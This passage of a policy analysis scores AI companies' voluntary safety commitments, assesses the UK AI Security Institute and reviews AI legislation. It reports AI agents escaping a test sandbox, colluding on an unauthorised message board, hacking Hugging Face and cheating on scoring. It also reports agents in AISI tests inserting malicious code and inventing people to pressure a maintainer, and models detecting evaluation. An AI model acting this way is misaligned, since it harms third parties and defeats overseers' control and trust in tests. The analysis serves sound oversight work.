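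Some individual indicators are more informative than the totals. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The commitments' vague wording made some points easy to earn. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with the commitment. They doubted whether such broad commitments mean much.

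They made three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Be precise.** The text should state the goal and what evidence would show that a company had reached it.
- **Fit the promise to the company.** It makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to protect model weights. The White House did better in 2024 with commitments on sexual images made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to match their different platforms.
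- **Let the public check.** Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment and what they would not have done otherwise.

The September 2026 accord ignores the second recommendation, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same duties as OpenAI.

### How the weighting changes a company's score

Wang and colleagues' main totals weight every indicator equally, so public reporting counts for seven thirtieths of a company's score and help for outsiders who find weaknesses counts for two thirtieths. Reporting has more indicators because the White House listed more things to report, not because anyone decided it was three and a half times as important.

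The alternative is to work out a percentage for each commitment and then average the eight percentages. For Google and Microsoft, this reverses the ranking:

| Commitment | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Sharing information | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Help for outsiders who find weaknesses | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Labelling AI content | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
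| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| **Equal weight for each indicator** | **23 of 30 = 76.7%** | **22 of 30 = 73.3%** |
| **Equal weight for each commitment** | **72.2%** | **73.5%** |

Google's extra point for public reporting is worth 3.3 percentage points under the first method but only 1.8 under the second. Microsoft's extra point for helping outsiders is worth 3.3 under the first method but 6.25 under the second, because that commitment has only two indicators.

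The choice matters more for some companies than others. IBM falls from 53 to 44 percent because it did well on reporting and labelling but scored zero on three commitments with few indicators. OpenAI rises from 83 to 85, and the average for all sixteen companies falls from 53 to 49.

Neither method is obviously right. If every commitment has equal weight, a promise to use AI against climate change counts as much as a promise to protect a dangerous model from theft. A government that cares most about severe harm might reasonably give extra weight to testing and security. It should choose the weights before anyone scores the companies, and also publish the totals under at least one other method so readers can see which rankings depend on the choice of weights.

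### Limits of the scores

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Google runs a large cloud business, so it very likely had cybersecurity practices that protected its model weights, but it received no point for them because the scorers found no public document that described them.

Wang and colleagues accept that a company could have kept its promises without publishing any evidence, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because they made the promises publicly and say they support transparency. The method also treats companies alike, because each controls what it publishes. Wang and colleagues add that at least one company had met each of the indicators on protecting model weights, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

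This is a good reason to ask companies to publish more, but it doesn't make a low score evidence of poor security. Meta's zero on model weights, for example, doesn't show that the company left them unprotected.

Scorers can also make the opposite mistake and give a company a point for a safeguard that works badly. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. Someone scoring Anthropic from its published documents could have confirmed that the monitoring existed but would not have found the weaknesses.

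The scores also don't show what companies would have done without making a promise. Wang and colleagues' standard search question covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, almost seven months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. The 33/50 programme had the same problem.

One remedy is to score each company on the day it signs and again a year later. Suppose a company meets 17 of 30 indicators when it signs and 20 a year later. Its final score is 67 percent, but the promise can explain at most three of the 20 indicators. Scoring similar companies that did not sign would help to show whether even those three came from the promise. If the other companies also gained three, the cause was probably something else, such as pressure from customers.

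Even a perfect scorecard would not hold a company to account by itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part definition of accountability: others can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. Scorecards help with the first part. A parliamentary committee that called in the lowest scorers to explain themselves would provide the second.

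### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each company promised a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the best-known developers among them, and smaller companies such as Naver, Cohere and Magic.

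The count depends partly on what qualifies as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six signatories without one: the three Chinese companies, Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. It treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. If those two documents count, fourteen of the twenty companies had kept the promise. The stricter count of twelve is closer to the Seoul text, which asked for a framework "focused on severe risks".

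Mistral's and Zhipu's missing frameworks matter more than Inflection's. Mistral and Zhipu continued to develop general-purpose models, while Inflection had stopped competing at the frontier, so its framework would have had little to cover.

A published framework may also fall short of what the company promised. Shortly after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared the original sixteen signatories' policies with each part of the Seoul text. It found that most of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part. Meta, for example, had published a framework, but it did not contain everything the company had promised. A good scorecard would record whether each company published a framework, whether it met the deadline, and whether the framework contained everything promised.

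A company can also publish a framework without publishing the results of using it. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Such a developer that published its first framework after that date may have been obeying the law rather than keeping its promise. The 2025 counts are therefore better evidence of what the voluntary commitment achieved than later counts would be.

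### When a company weakens its framework

Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* allows this if the company explains the change and its reasons in public.

Anthropic's is the clearest case. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish such a policy, which it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one developer does little for safety by stopping if its rivals continue.

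The argument has some force, as Dawson and Segerson's example of the two polluters showed. But Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the promise, and a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep.

METR's policy director said the change was more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic AI risks. The director also worried that giving up fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger grows gradually and no single step causes alarm.

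It is harder to judge whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment. The company explained its reasons for the change, as the Seoul text requires, but the commitment it dropped was its own version of the Seoul promise to hold back a model that crossed its risk thresholds. A fair scorecard would give credit for the explanation and separately record that the policy had become weaker.

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four of which came after the one that dropped the pause. Most readers will not compare nine long documents, so it would help if companies marked every deleted promise and gave the reason beside it.

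Critics should also avoid penalizing companies for being open. Anthropic attracted criticism because anyone could see what it had removed from its framework. A company that never published one avoids this criticism. A scorecard should therefore rank a company with a weakened framework above one that has none, as long as the remaining promises require something of the company.

### What to look for when the Accord's deadlines pass

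Stan lists the accord's deadlines, which cover five steps for each of the six companies. A scorecard would need only 30 answers, and one person could probably complete it in a few days.

| Check after | Question | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Has the company formed a team to monitor model safety? | The name of its head, its size and the date it started | A new title for an existing team |
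| 31 December | Has it hired an external auditor? | The auditor confirms the contract and what it covers | The company says it has chosen one |
| 31 December | Has it announced a timeline for its technical controls? | A date for each control | A general plan for 2027 |
| 31 January | Does it have minimum standards for those controls? | Published targets that an auditor could test | A statement that standards exist |
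| 31 January | Has an independent board committee met to review compliance? | The members' names and the date of the meeting | A promise to meet soon |

The White House may announce that the companies complied, just as it announced the deadlines. That alone would be weak evidence, because the administration wants the accord to look successful.

The scorecard needs at least three possible answers: "yes", "no" and "not disclosed". The companies promised to hire auditors but not to name them, so a company that says nothing may still have kept its promise. The January date for the board meeting is only an aim, so if a committee meets in March, the scorecard should record a missed aim rather than a broken promise.

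Observers should record now what each company had in place before it signed on 29 September. Anthropic, for example, already had its partnership with Accenture. If it names Accenture as its auditor, it will have met the deadline, but probably not because of the accord.

The accord's ban on unintended hacking has no deadline and already applies. Outsiders can sometimes check compliance without the company's help, because the owner of a system may notice a break-in and report it. An observer should keep a dated list of such incidents since September and record whether the company or the victim disclosed each one first.

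Since the auditors have no deadline, observers should check again in mid-2027 and ask each company whether its auditor has completed a report, whether the auditor found any failed controls, and what the company did about them.

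## Judging whether a government initiative met its stated aims

Outsiders can check a government's promises much as they would a company's. The main difficulty is that governments tend to give their AI initiatives broad aims, such as building a shared understanding of risk, and officials can usually find something afterwards that seems to meet those aims.

### The procedure

A fair assessment takes four steps:

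1. Copy the aims from the founding document before reading what the initiative has published about its successes. If ministers later changed the aims, score the old ones too. Otherwise a government can meet any aim by rewriting it.
2. Sort the evidence into activity, results and effects. Testing a model is an activity. If the company repairs a safeguard because of the test, that is a result. The effect, if there is one, is that fewer people come to harm.
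3. Ask what would have happened without the initiative.
4. Write down what evidence would show failure, and look for it as hard as for evidence of success.

Evidence of the effect of AISI's work on GPT-5 is limited. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that the institute found, which was a good result. But nobody can say whether the fixes prevented an attack, and CEPA's article does not mention how many of the weaknesses OpenAI's own staff would have found.

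A company could answer that last question with little effort if, before the institute reports, it sealed a list of the weaknesses its staff already know about. Suppose the institute then reports 12 weaknesses, and 7 are on the list and a hired contractor has found 2 of the others. The institute should take credit for discovering only the remaining 3. The other 9 findings may still have been useful, since an outside report can persuade managers to fix something their engineers have complained about for weeks.

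What counts as evidence of failure depends on the initiative's aim. An institute set up to warn ministers has failed if they first learn of a dangerous AI capability from the news. A summit meant to start lasting cooperation has failed if, a year later, signing has not changed how the signatories behave.

### AISI against its founding aims

In November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute's three functions were to test advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and help others exchange information. The department expected better tests to act as "an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks", and wanted the institute's findings to inform British regulation.

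| Founding aim | Activity | Result | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise surprise and give early warning | Regular tests of hacking, biology and autonomy | General warnings about hacking and escapes, but no specific warning before July 2026 | Partly met |
| Test advanced models | 16 models by November 2024, more than 30 by December 2025 | Companies fixed some weaknesses | Mostly met, where companies gave access |
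| Carry out basic safety research | Its own papers, and 60 outside projects through a £27 million fund with partners | New methods and tools; too early to judge most grants | Clear activity, unknown effects |
| Help others exchange information | Inspect, joint tests, the secretariat for the scientific report | Other governments and some companies use Inspect | Mostly met, but slowly for the public |
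| Inform regulation | Advice to ministers | No British law on frontier AI by early 2026 | Little to show, mainly because ministers had not legislated |

The companies' behaviour is better evidence of success than the number of models tested, which is the easiest figure to quote but the least informative. OpenAI let AISI test its safeguards against biological misuse every week from May 2025 and gave it non-public tools, according to BrainAI's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI post. A company under no obligation to do this would probably stop if its engineers were learning nothing from it.

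The record of repairs only partly supports a UK government factsheet's claim that AISI's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems". The claim seems true for GPT-5 but is unconfirmed for GPT-5.5, because AISI could not check OpenAI's final safeguards. AISI could settle such questions by publishing a dated list of the weaknesses it reported, with the technical details removed, and marking each one as fixed, unfixed or unchecked.

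Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests on AI models, has a stronger claim to success. AISI released it in April 2024 and reported in its first-year review that other governments and some of the leading developers were using it. Large companies could have managed with their own tools, but a shared one lets a second laboratory repeat a test and check the result. It also saves smaller institutes from having to build their own.

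AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of trends across two years of tests. Until then the institute had mostly shared its results with officials and companies, as AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges, although it had published some individual evaluations. Secrecy is sensible for a method of making a pathogen, but it is harder to defend for the general finding that models are improving quickly, and the founding paper had promised "publicly accountable" evaluations.

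AISI no longer has all of its original aims. Its founding paper said early tests would probably cover biased outputs and systemic discrimination, but the government dropped bias from the institute's focus in 2025. AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the mission had "sharpened" (Beaumont, 2025), though someone who had joined to work on discrimination might disagree with that description. AISI still studies other effects on society, including how AI persuades people and what chatbots tell voters.

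Nearly all this evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), its parent department or admirers. The Commons science committee has questioned the institute's mandate and independence, but its members normally cannot read sensitive test results. Auditors with security clearance could ask companies in confidence which weaknesses AISI found first, and compare the answers with the £66 million a year that the institute says it receives. Ministers have a reason to order such an audit, because the founding paper made funding for the rest of the decade depend on the institute's "demonstrating the continued requirement" for it.

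### The Bletchley summit against its objectives

Britain announced five objectives in September 2023, two months before the summit. The table paraphrases them.

| Objective | What the summit produced | What lasted | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that frontier AI carries risks and that governments need to act | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Less agreement: the US did not back the second scientific report | Met at the time, then weakened |
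| Start a process for international cooperation | Plans for a scientific report and more summits | The report continues; the summits have moved towards trade and adoption | Mostly met |
| Identify what companies should do to make frontier AI safer | Six companies' safety policies; a statement on testing | The Seoul commitments; 12 of 20 signatories had published frameworks by December 2025 | Partly met |
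| Find areas for joint research, including tests and standards | Support for testing by governments | Joint tests and a network of institutes | Met |
| Show that safe development will let people use AI for good | Mostly speeches | Nothing that anyone could measure | Too vague to score |

The summit's results look respectable on four of its five objectives, partly because Britain set objectives that were easy to meet. Agreeing to meet again is enough to "start a process", and none of the objectives required a company to change a model or a government to pass a law. The department itself described a more demanding purpose for the summit, which was collaboration on both identifying and mitigating risks. The summit did much more to identify risks than to mitigate them.

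Some of the announcements that week would have come anyway. American officials had been drafting Biden's executive order for months, the G7 was already working on its code of conduct, and Anthropic had published its safety policy in September. The declaration depended much more on the summit. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the US and China signed, and it is hard to think of another event in 2023 that would have led both governments to sign the same text. The scientific report probably also needed a host willing to commission and staff it.

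In 2023, the meeting would have counted as a failure if China had stayed away or if no country had agreed to host a second one. Neither happened. The record is worse on the stricter test of whether signatories still acted on the declaration, because 90 countries endorsed a text in Delhi that did not mention safety.

### A paper that rates AISI on six dimensions

One weakness of judging an institution by its own aims is that the aims may have been too modest. Rost avoids this in an April 2026 paper by applying the same six questions, taken mainly from political theory, to six arrangements: algorithms used in criminal sentencing, American rules for medical AI, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear inspections, AISI, and AI companies' voluntary commitments. Rost rates each arrangement on each question as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

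The paper also publishes the rules for each rating, so a reader can check whether Rost followed them. For AISI, the match is uneven.

| Dimension | Question, roughly | Rost's rating | What Rost's rules suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could the people affected accept the reasons for its decisions? | Strained | Strained |
| Accountability | Can others see its conduct, question it and impose consequences? | Adequate | Adequate for AISI, failing for the companies |
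| Corrigibility | Can an outsider correct or halt the AI system? | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Strained | Strained or failing |
| Subsidiarity | Does the right level of government hold authority? | Adequate | Adequate or strained |
| Institutional resilience | Would it keep working after a shock? | Strained | Strained |

The corrigibility rating is the clearest mistake. Rost rates AISI as "failing" because it cannot compel a company to change or withhold a model. But the paper defines "failing" as having no external mechanism to correct a system, and "strained" as having correction mainly through voluntary compliance. The GPT-5 repairs fit the definition of "strained" almost exactly.

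Rost rates voluntary commitments "strained" on corrigibility, which is higher than AISI's rating, because companies can correct their own models. But companies can still do that when a British tester points out a fault, so the two arrangements should have the same rating, or AISI's should be slightly better. Rost concedes that a reviewer might call the voluntary commitments "failing" too, although the paper's appendix leaves this rating out of its list of borderline cases.

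Rost defines accountability as that of whoever the arrangement governs, which here would mean the AI companies. Most of the evidence for the "adequate" rating, however, concerns AISI's own openness: its reports, its free software and its appearances before Parliament. This evidence gives good reason to think Parliament can question AISI, but it barely addresses whether anyone can punish a company that ignores AISI. Under Rost's rules, an arrangement without consequences is failing.

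Rost's supporting claim that the US withdrew from joint testing commitments is also too broad. The US missed the international network's third exercise, but UK AISI lists a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with CAISI in July 2026, after the paper came out.

These corrections would not change the paper's overall findings much. AISI would still be strained or failing on four dimensions, or five if accountability means the companies' accountability. The voluntary commitments would still be weak on all six. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, was the only rater and presents the patterns as hypotheses for others to test. Adding a second rater would be an easy improvement.

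Rost assesses how institutions are designed, not how well they perform, which is the larger limitation for judging AISI's record. Whether an institute finds a dangerous flaw does not depend only on its legal powers. The paper does show that any early-warning system is limited, because a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and Rost cites research in which they did so with nearly 80 percent accuracy.

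### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested the early-warning aim. OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack with the standard safety measures removed. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

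*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

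| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | An agent first tries to leave the test environment |
| 13 July | The attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has contained the break-in, announces it; OpenAI realises that its agent was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 31 July | Democrats on a House committee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it is slowing model development to improve security |
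| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

The FBI was the first government agency to hear of the hack, and it heard from the victim, Hugging Face. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, relaying Reuters, reports that Hugging Face had contacted the bureau before OpenAI got in touch. Paganini (2026), summarising the same investigation, says the FBI was alerted well before OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI therefore could not have warned a testing institute in time. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also went beyond Hugging Face, breaking into four accounts on four services.

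#### Had AISI warned anyone?

A warning is useful if it comes before the event, is specific enough to act on, and reaches someone who can act. AISI's warnings were timely but rather general. In March 2026 it published the first benchmark to test whether AI agents can break out of the closed environments in which developers test them. In May it reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased.

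AISI's clearest success was its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos model. CEPA recounts that AISI published the evaluation within a week of getting access, warning that the model could hack into critical infrastructure that had been secure. Anthropic had already judged the model too dangerous to release, so AISI only confirmed the danger, but that is still useful to a minister who does not want to rely on a company's word.

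AISI gave less warning about what models would do with these abilities. In December 2025 the UK government announced that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, though it said that tracking early signs was essential. It also called the Trends Report "not a prediction about the future", which is reasonable scientific caution but fits poorly with an early-warning role. AISI's finding that models cheated in all its hacking evaluations was much closer to what went wrong at OpenAI, but it came out on 21 July, eight days after the attack had ended.

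The most damaging evidence comes from AISI's own laboratory. Between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement, agents in one of AISI's hacking evaluations went beyond the scope of the test. AISI had given them open internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs and attributes 17 of those actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

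AISI had reason to expect trouble. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* (2026) reported that same week that a model had tried to hack the institute's testing systems. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It clearly failed here in its mission to minimise surprise.

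AISI handled the aftermath better. Staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped every run within an hour, told GitHub, and published an account that included their own mistakes. They have also begun to look for the behaviour deliberately. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A warning this specific was missing in July, and developers now have no good reason to ignore it.

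#### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI investigated its own agents, at first jointly with Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they would cover and could redact their report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

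The investigation was useful, but OpenAI could have refused to allow it. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records after a US plane crash without the airline's consent. The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

Governments had few ways to learn more. The FBI could investigate a crime, but *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the bureau declined to comment. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for a briefing and objected that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened, but as the minority party they could not compel an answer. In Britain, a minister spoke of "material national security risks", according to *The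 Digital Sovereignty Brief #7* (informationmatters).

OpenAI itself made the most consequential decision. It slowed the development of its models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). California did not sue the company until November, four months after the event.

### The reply that institutes had no power to prevent it

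Defenders can point out that nobody gave the institutes the power to prevent such an attack, so it would be wrong to blame AISI for the break-in. AISI could not enter OpenAI's offices, inspect a test or order anyone to stop one. Testing before release would not have helped much either, because the attack happened inside the company and one of the models involved was still unreleased.

This is right about prevention, but it does not excuse a poor forecast or AISI's own incident, which took place on systems the institute controlled.

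The reply also shifts the assessment from the institute to the ministers who designed it. AISI wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, and called this a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. Ministers therefore knew about the gap more than a year and a half before the attack. An assessor can reasonably conclude that AISI did most of what the government asked of it, and that the government asked for too little.

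Extra powers would not necessarily have stopped the attack. An inspector with a legal right to enter OpenAI on 10 July would have had no reason to go, since the company's staff had noticed nothing. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the guardrails it uses on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI might have caught the agents within hours under a rule requiring companies to monitor internal tests as closely as public products, and officials would have known whom to call if companies had a duty to report break-ins.

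## Replacing voluntary commitments with law

To turn AI companies' promises into legal duties, a legislature has to decide what should trigger the law, which promises to include, who will enforce them, what the penalties will be, and how to keep companies sharing information once officials can punish them. The EU, China and several American states have already answered most of these questions. In early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious proposals but had passed none.

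### What should trigger a law

Much of American legislators' urgency has come from incidents. Six members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, called such a breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. A month later another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

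Despite the urgency, Congress did not pass a law. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as lacking consensus and the president as still opposed to regulation.

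Waiting for an incident before legislating is also risky because the first serious one could be the worst. A legislature could instead pass a law early, with some duties that begin automatically if companies miss a stated target. For example, Congress could make annual audits compulsory for every frontier developer if any signatory of the September 2026 accord has no completed audit by 30 June 2027. Companies would take this more seriously than a minister's warning, because the duties would take effect without another vote. The power to stop an immediately dangerous model should apply from the first day, since officials cannot predict when an emergency will happen.

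### Which promises to codify

The voluntary commitments best suited to becoming law are those that outsiders can check and that careful companies already keep. Such a law adds little burden for those companies and mostly affects the others. Published safety frameworks are one example, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on requiring them. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047, state legislators moved away from liability and towards transparency, with bills in California, New York and Michigan.

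The statute should not include promises to prioritise research or use AI on society's greatest challenges, because a court could not tell whether a company had broken them.

The law should require incident reporting, but it is hard to define what counts as an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Hugging Face agents broke into another company's systems without physically hurting anyone, so a lawyer could argue that the developer had nothing to report. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have covered "loss of control" without requiring actual harm.

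A company's internal use of its models needs the same care, because one of the two models involved in that break-in was still unreleased. The table compares how three texts treat the main promises.

| Promise | EU AI Act and its code | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Companies give it to the regulator and publish a summary where necessary | Large developers publish it and follow it | Same, with minimum contents set by a regulator |
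| Let outsiders check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Companies describe how they use outside assessors | A yearly audit, and a licensed verifier for the largest companies |
| Report serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To a new official in the Commerce Department |
| Control risks from internal use | Purely internal use may fall outside the Act | Regular summaries to a state office | Reports, and emergency orders if necessary |

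### The EU's law and its code of practice

The EU has the fullest example of *co-regulation*, in which the law sets duties and industry helps work out in detail how to meet them. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act leaves most of the detail to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups.

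A company can decline to sign the code but still has to obey the Act. Signing gives a company an agreed way to show that it complies. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from the European Commission. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

By August 2025, the European code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Mistral's signature is good evidence for this approach, because the company had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. The code requires developers whose models carry systemic risk to write such a framework for a regulator to read.

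The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before ordering anything, officials may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, much like the persuasion at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. It is too early to judge whether companies fear these powers, which are four months old.

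### California, New York and China

SB 53 applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must explain any important change to their published framework within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a release.

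SB 53 makes companies follow rules they write themselves, which gives them a reason to write less demanding ones. Within two months of the law taking effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. It cited its rivals as the reason, but company lawyers now also have a legal reason to object to such promises. A regulator can limit this problem by setting minimum requirements for what the rules must contain, as the July FRONTIER Act proposed.

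New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an office within the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final law dropped the legislature's original ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

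Chinese officials, by contrast, can keep a model from the public. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company applies to the provincial office of the internet regulator, which reviews the application before the national office does. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a random sample.

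This shows that a government can run a pass-or-fail test before release when it knows what it wants to measure. Chinese officials mainly wanted to measure forbidden content, and they could write a list of questions to test for it. Writing such a list for loss of control would be much harder. The measures also exempt models not offered to the Chinese public, so an unreleased agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would not have gone through the filing.

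### Britain's promised bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That July the King's Speech, which sets out a British government's legislative plans, said ministers would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". By early 2026 the government had not passed a law imposing these requirements, nor had it given AISI the statutory footing it planned in 2024.

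The effect of the delay became clear in September 2026, when Anthropic did not submit its Mythos 5.1 model to AISI. British officials could ask for the model but had no legal power to demand it. A short bill could give AISI a right to information and early access, but it would not force an American company to sell in Britain, so ministers would still need an understanding with Washington.

### The American federal bills

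The federal proposals grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. According to Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would make the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers national standards. It would also have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that overriding those laws made it harmful on balance. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

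Seven weeks later its core became the FRONTIER Act, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

- **Any developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations** would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
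- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also publish and follow a safety framework and have a yearly audit.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation, with access to unredacted records at any time.

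If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary would need fresh findings to renew it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court.

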